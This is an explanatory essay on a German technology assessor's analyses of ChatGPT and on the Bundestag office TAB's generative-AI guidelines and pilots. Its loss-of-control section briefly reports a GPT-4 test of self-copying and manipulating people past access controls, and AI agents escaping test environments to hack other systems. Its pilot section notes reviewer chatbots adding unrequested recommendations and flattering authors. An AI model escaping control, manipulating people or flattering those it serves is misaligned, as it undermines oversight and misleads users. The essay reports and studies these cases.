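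Albrecht was more worried about inequality. Earlier digital tools had often widened the gap between pupils because good students got more out of them, which the TAB had already identified as a likely problem in its 2016 education study. ChatGPT might narrow the gap by helping children whose parents cannot help with homework, but the first reports from classrooms pointed to a wider one. Writing a good prompt, the instruction a user gives the system, takes skill, and Albrecht also expected the cost of using such systems to rise. The systems worked better in English than in other languages, and they could repeat prejudices from their training texts, for instance about women or religious minorities.

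### Disinformation and public debate

The part on disinformation is closest to Albrecht's old subject. Language models make propaganda campaigns cheaper and more effective, and readers can hardly tell the texts from human ones. He reports that experts considered the available countermeasures, from detection software to media education, insufficient. Language models also do damage without bad intentions. Before them, readers could often judge a text by its form, because careless work tended to be badly written. Once every text is well written, readers have to check the content, and nobody can do this for everything they read.

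Albrecht fears that people could lose trust in public discourse as the place where democratic opinions form. In the Hamburg debate of 2001/2002, the discussion went well even though some participants played with invented identities, but each of them was a person who could read a reply and change their mind. With a thousand automated contributions, there is nobody to convince, which is a worse problem for deliberative democracy than a few insincere people.

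### Power in few hands

Five companies had developed the 24 best-known generative models, according to a survey Albrecht cites. Training costs so much that few others could keep up. Microsoft invested about $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in January 2023. The companies also collect data from their users, which helps them stay ahead. Academic researchers risk becoming dependent on these companies, as they already are on a few large scientific publishers.

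More than 1,000 researchers had built an open alternative, BLOOM, with carefully chosen texts in many languages. But openness also has risks. Meta had given researchers access to its model LLaMA on request, and unknown people soon put it on the internet, where anyone could adapt it for harmful purposes. Albrecht mentions both cases but does not say how he would weigh concentration against misuse.

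### Regulation and research

Albrecht discusses the political questions in the final chapter, though the paper offers no policy options. He writes that language models affect the foundations of how people handle knowledge and live together, so it is appropriate for the state to set the terms. Three things seem especially urgent to him: more transparency about training data and the behaviour of models, a way to recognise machine-written texts, and effective protection of users' data.

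Albrecht had most confidence in rules that cover several countries, above all the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Until it came into force, he wanted politicians to identify urgent gaps and which existing laws could fill them. Public authorities might need their own guidelines. He also considered voluntary measures, such as urging developers to discuss their work with other disciplines and the public.

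The Act became law and now applies to the companies Albrecht wrote about. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026). The draft that Albrecht cites treated AI in education as high-risk, which would have meant strict rules for it, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). In some areas, the period for which Albrecht wanted stopgaps has therefore lasted more than three years.

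Albrecht sees a need for more research on meaningful tests for AI systems, on bias, and on a theory of why the models work at all. He wants computer scientists and social scientists to do more of this research together. He also recommends continuous monitoring, so that politicians notice harmful developments early. Weßels went further in a written statement for the Bundestag's Digital Committee in May 2023. She complained that responsibility was spread across too many places for the state to react quickly, and urged the government to set up a cross-ministry unit to monitor and steer generative AI.

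Albrecht contrasts this with the developers, who seemed to be driven largely by competition. Technology companies had built data protection departments, but the ethics of using AI came second. He points to existing approaches to responsible research and innovation, the subject of his work in SYNENERGENE, and suggests that closer links between research and regulation could act as a counterweight. It is hard to see why competing companies would slow down for that unless regulators had real powers.

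### Loss of control

Albrecht does not discuss whether people could lose control of AI systems or whether such systems could cause a catastrophe. When he writes about safety, he means offensive or illegal answers, misuse by criminals, and harm to particular users. Two footnotes come close to discussing these larger risks. One describes OpenAI's test of whether GPT-4 could go online by itself, copy itself and manipulate people into getting it past access controls. Albrecht cites this as an example of how the company tested its safeguards and does not comment on it. The other lists several public appeals from early 2023, including the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. He refers readers to two critics of the letter and says in the main text that the appeals seem to have very different intentions.

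The omission is understandable in a paper about a chatbot that could not compare iron with feathers. It also follows from his method. Judging a technology only by its concrete uses directs attention to the therapist's office, the newsroom and the school, and leaves no obvious place for a danger that comes from the model's own behaviour, whatever people use it for. Regulators now face a version of what was in the footnote. Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

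## How does Albrecht think scientific advisers should use generative AI?

Technology assessors spend much of their time finding texts, judging them and rewriting their content for politicians. Language models can attempt all of this, unlike synthetic biology, which Albrecht had studied as an outsider. In *ChatGPT als doppelte Herausforderung für die Wissenschaft* (roughly "ChatGPT as a double challenge for science"), Albrecht (2024) therefore treats language models both as a subject for technology assessment and as a possible tool for it. He writes that using a chatbot for a scientific study might still have sounded absurd in October 2022. A year later, the journal *Nature* was advising researchers on which chatbot suited which task.

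Albrecht wrote the chapter alone. Most of his later publications on the question have several authors, so they present the group's views.

### The 2024 chapter: two uses and many doubts

Albrecht sees two main uses for generative AI in policy advice, drawing largely on a 2023 *Nature* article by Chris Tyler and colleagues. One is searching the literature. A model could go through far more scientific and media texts than a person can, in more languages, and pick out their questions, methods and results. It might also find perspectives that the researchers had missed. The other use is drafting. Reports for decision-makers mostly follow a set pattern, and advisers write them under great time pressure, so a model could write first drafts of a summary or an overview of current law.

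People were also discussing reports that adapt automatically to each reader's interests. That would be awkward for the TAB, because the parliamentary groups could hardly reach consensus on a report if each read a different version.

Albrecht's first practical objection is that weighing scientific evidence or political options requires values and experience of the real world, which a model trained on selected data doesn't have. Models can also leave important points out of a summary, and their texts tend to be too predictable to make good advice. Because models are unreliable, someone has to check everything they produce, and Albrecht leaves open whether the productivity gains found in other fields would remain after this checking. He also rules out entering sensitive information until someone can guarantee that it stays confidential.

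Other objections are political. Albrecht cites the philosopher Davis Baird, who argued that scientific instruments carry the values of the people who designed them. One study found a left-liberal slant in ChatGPT's texts, which is a problem for an office that has to be impartial. Human authors also have political leanings, but enough people review the TAB's reports to catch many of them. If many advisers rely on the same few models, however, the advisers' errors will all be biased in the same direction, and the reviewers may be using those models as well.

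Models also repeat the patterns in their training data, so they may miss social perspectives that are too new to appear there. A model can still find a neglected view that has been published, but it is much less likely to find one that hardly anybody has written down yet. An office that studies new technologies needs those views too.

Albrecht concludes that all this makes any use outside experiments questionable for the time being.

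### Merton's norms

He still wanted researchers to try the tools, and justified this with two norms that the American sociologist Robert Merton thought science depends on. The first, universalism, requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it. Albrecht reads this, in what he admits is a slightly shortened version, as openness to contributions from every possible source, which today can include language models. The second, organised scepticism, requires scientists to question everything as a matter of principle. Albrecht thinks this is especially appropriate for language models, because their output doesn't indicate any uncertainty.

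The appeal to universalism is the weaker half of the argument. Merton's norm is about how scientists should judge existing claims, and it doesn't oblige them to look for more. It also works partly because human authors can answer questions and have a reputation to lose. Albrecht grants some of this when he notes the consensus that a model's output counts only in combination with what people do, and that journals refuse to list chatbots as authors because only people can take responsibility.

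Organised scepticism is more important. Checking must be organised so that it does not depend on how careful one author is. Albrecht therefore asks for new laws, standards, tests and guidelines for good scientific practice. He also wants the experiments to continue because technology assessors deal with very large social problems, and he thinks technical help with them is welcome in principle.

### What good advice requires

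Rules need a purpose, and the next paper tries to supply one. Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in policy-oriented technology assessment*, start from what makes advice to politicians good. The six authors come from ITAS, the TAB and the TAB's Austrian counterpart, ITA. Albrecht is the last of them. They describe offices like the TAB as "boundary organisations", which mediate between science and politics and have to stay independent of both. Such an office succeeds in the long run if its work has three qualities:

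- credibility: it meets scientific standards and treats different views in a balanced way
- salience: it deals with a topical problem that politicians have, in language they understand, and arrives in time
- legitimacy: the office is independent of parties and interest groups, and works closely and openly with parliament

Generative AI promises most for salience, since speed and readable prose are part of it. The danger is mainly to the other two.

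The group considers four uses of generative AI: producing texts and images, exploratory searches, content analysis and generating ideas. In content analysis, a model labels passages in documents, for instance by topic, and early studies suggest that this can speed up the work considerably without extra training. To help generate ideas, a model can write future scenarios or create "personas", invented people who represent typical groups. The group also mentions "living reviews", research overviews that researchers update with the help of AI as new studies appear.

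Jahnel and colleagues then explain why the tools are hard to use in technology assessment. They work best with large collections of similar texts, such as journal articles, but technology assessors often have a few documents of very different kinds, on a subject so new that little has been published about it. Personas are also a problem, because when social researchers had language models simulate survey answers, the simulated opinions were more uniform than those of the real groups. In Albrecht's disability project, for instance, a persona would be a poor substitute for the disabled authors.

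The evidence is mixed. The group cites a study on depression in which ChatGPT followed medical guidelines more consistently and judged more impartially than some doctors.

Part of the paper is outdated. The group writes that nobody should expect logical problem-solving from language models, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 have shown otherwise. But the group's main worry is whether people can check the results, because the same question can produce a different answer each time and nobody can reconstruct how the model arrived at it. Better reasoning helps advisers less than one might expect, since a computer can check a proof but not a summary of a political debate.

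Even if developers solved these problems, the group would not give a "green light". It lists the energy and water that data centres use, badly paid workers in poor countries, unsettled copyright questions and Europe's dependence on American and Chinese companies. These are good reasons to regulate the industry, but a small office that uses a chatbot contributes very little to any of these problems. The group's worry about lost skills applies more directly to the office itself, because researchers who leave more and more of the reading and analysis to a model may eventually be unable to tell when it is wrong.

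Jahnel and colleagues conclude that advisers should not use generative AI "without reflection" in ongoing projects. They want the institutions in the field to divide up regular, documented experiments, because nobody yet had reliable findings on AI in policy advice. They also want special guidelines, since the general ones for science don't cover salience and legitimacy. They suggest that the profession draft a common version, for example through the EPTA network, which each institution could adapt. They write that the Bundestag would have to be involved in the TAB's own version.

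### The TAB's guidelines

The first version of the guidelines was for the TAB itself. TAB (2025) published the German original in November 2025, and neither it nor the English translation names an individual author. According to TATuP's *TA Focus* (2026), a news column in a technology assessment journal, a TAB working group analysed the possible uses and risks with colleagues from ITAS and developed the guidelines. Albrecht is listed second among six authors on a blog post in which the group describes this work as its own. So he very probably contributed, but the guidelines are the office's position, not a statement of his personal views.

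Under the rules in TAB (2025), staff may use generative AI at every stage of a study, including for programming and data analysis. They may also have it write new text, for instance from their notes. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, is stricter. Jahnel and colleagues report that it does not permit passages generated from a prompt and wants people to write its texts.

In return, staff take full responsibility for whatever they use. They must check every output by "triangulation", which normally means comparing it with other sources or methods. AI must never be the only source for a publication or an important decision. Staff should disclose which tool they used and for what, except for spelling and grammar checks. They may enter confidential material, such as an unpublished expert report, only into tools that comply with European data protection law, do not store data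 for long and do not train on it. They should also ask beforehand whether AI adds clear value to the task, and prefer tools that do less environmental and social harm. These rules also apply to outside experts working for the TAB.

TAB excludes three things:

- adopting AI-generated text without checking it
- tools that get access to a user's password-protected services and act there on the user's behalf
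- automated decisions, for instance when the office evaluates expert reports or bids

The ban on tools that act for the user is provisional. The office will review it once the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight are clearer.

The copyright rule may be the hardest to follow. Staff may enter copyrighted material only if the owner has given permission. Taken literally, this excludes journal articles without an open licence, which rules out much of the content analysis that the guidelines allow elsewhere.

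### From objections to rules

In the 2024 chapter, Albrecht doubted whether advisers should use generative AI outside experiments. By May 2026, TAB reported that it was using generative AI in its daily work and continuing the trials.

Most of his objections to generative AI remain as conditions on its use. The unreliability that made use questionable in 2024 is now a reason to check every output. The ban on automated evaluation preserves the role of human judgement. His objection about confidentiality was always conditional, and the condition is now easier to meet because KIT offers a toolbox with secure access to several language models, some of them run locally.

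The guidelines address the two political objections less well. They require staff to check outputs for balance and bias, but give no method for finding a slight slant that may show up only across many texts. They also have no specific rule about perspectives that are too new to be in the training data.

The guidelines also contain less about parliament than the joint paper led one to expect. In *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*, the blog post on the group's work, Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) write that the guidelines take account of the special criteria for non-partisan advice. Most of the rules, however, would suit any careful research institute. The clearest exception is the ban on letting AI evaluate expert reports, since the TAB relies so heavily on them.

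According to TAB, the TA rapporteurs received the guidelines well, and the discussions dealt particularly with scientific integrity and independent, non-partisan judgement. There is no record of whether these politicians had any say in the drafting.

The same activity report is an early example of disclosure in practice. Its imprint states that tools "such as" MS Copilot and DeepL Write helped with individual steps, without specifying which. The guidelines permit this because they let authors choose the form of disclosure, but their model wording names each tool together with its task. A member of parliament reading a TAB study would want to know whether Copilot was used to polish sentences or to summarise evidence.

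### The experiments

The working group, TAKI, has existed since spring 2024. It held workshops to find possible uses for AI, and the TAB asked similar offices in Europe and the United States what they were doing. A poster by researchers from KIT and the TAB, *Addressing Generative AI in Technology Assessment and Scientific Policy Advice* (2025), presents views from institutions in the US, Britain, Finland and Norway. ITAS colleagues who specialise in evaluating research help the group assess its trials. For each use, Riousset and colleagues ask whether AI is justified, merely nice to have or counterproductive. Early pilots included chatbots that help researchers get started on a new subject and one for science communication, but the post gives no detailed results.

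Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*, a second post in the same series, report on two pilots at more length. (Johanna Mehler is a data scientist who joined in February 2025 to support the trials.)

One pilot is part of the TAB's foresight work, which looks for early signs of change in systems such as energy, health and water supply. The team collected more than 1.2 million posts from social media and newspapers and ran a topic model, which groups texts by their wording without anyone defining the topics beforehand. Generative AI then summarised the resulting topics.

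The results helped the researchers confirm what they had found by hand, spot gaps and see connections between developments. But the unbalanced collection of texts distorted the picture, and some results were false, so checking took a lot of time. This is still the best case from the TAB's own experience for wider use, because ten researchers cannot read a million posts and would otherwise have to do without this analysis. Generative AI produced only part of the result, though, because topic modelling, a separate technique, did the sorting.

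In the other pilot, the team used AI as a critic. They set up three chatbots to review drafts in the roles of a scientific advisory board, a policy adviser and a "societal sounding board" meant to represent a diverse public. At a meeting in Bern in October 2025, the team and colleagues from other parliamentary offices tested the chatbots on an EPTA report.

The chatbots were good at finding repetitive sections and statements based more on hype than on events. Participants also liked their suggestions on wording and possible bias. But the comments were incomplete, and the chatbots sometimes added unrequested political recommendations. They also praised the successful parts too much, which is a serious fault in a reviewer. Some participants thought the chatbots took more time than they saved, while others valued the extra information. Mehler and colleagues don't report how many of the comments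 were correct, so it is hard to say who was right. They suggest trying a panel of chatbots next. That might add more points of view, but chatbots running on the same model could easily miss the same problems.

Albrecht seems to see promise in using generative AI for feedback. On 3 December 2025 he gave a talk titled *Generative AI in the practice of scientific policy advice* (2025) at a symposium in Karlsruhe. According to Dähms's *Meeting report* (2026), he named the integration of different perspectives, feedback and quality checks as opportunities, and cognitive biases and long-term consequences as risks. The main uses in the 2024 chapter were searching and drafting. Using a model to criticise a draft is safer than using it to write one, because the author can ignore a bad comment but may miss a bad paragraph. The author still has to avoid being swayed by flattering feedback.

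Mehler and colleagues have so far found no significant time savings overall on complicated work, because supervising the results takes expertise and time. The tools did save time on small, repetitive tasks such as translations and image descriptions, and on single steps within larger studies. In the first four interviews that ITAS researchers held with TAB staff, the general impression was that work had become somewhat faster, though much was still being tried out. The staff also noticed their work shifting from writing towards selecting data and checking quality. They thought that generative AI was increasing the amount of text in circulation, which made them need the tools to cope with it.
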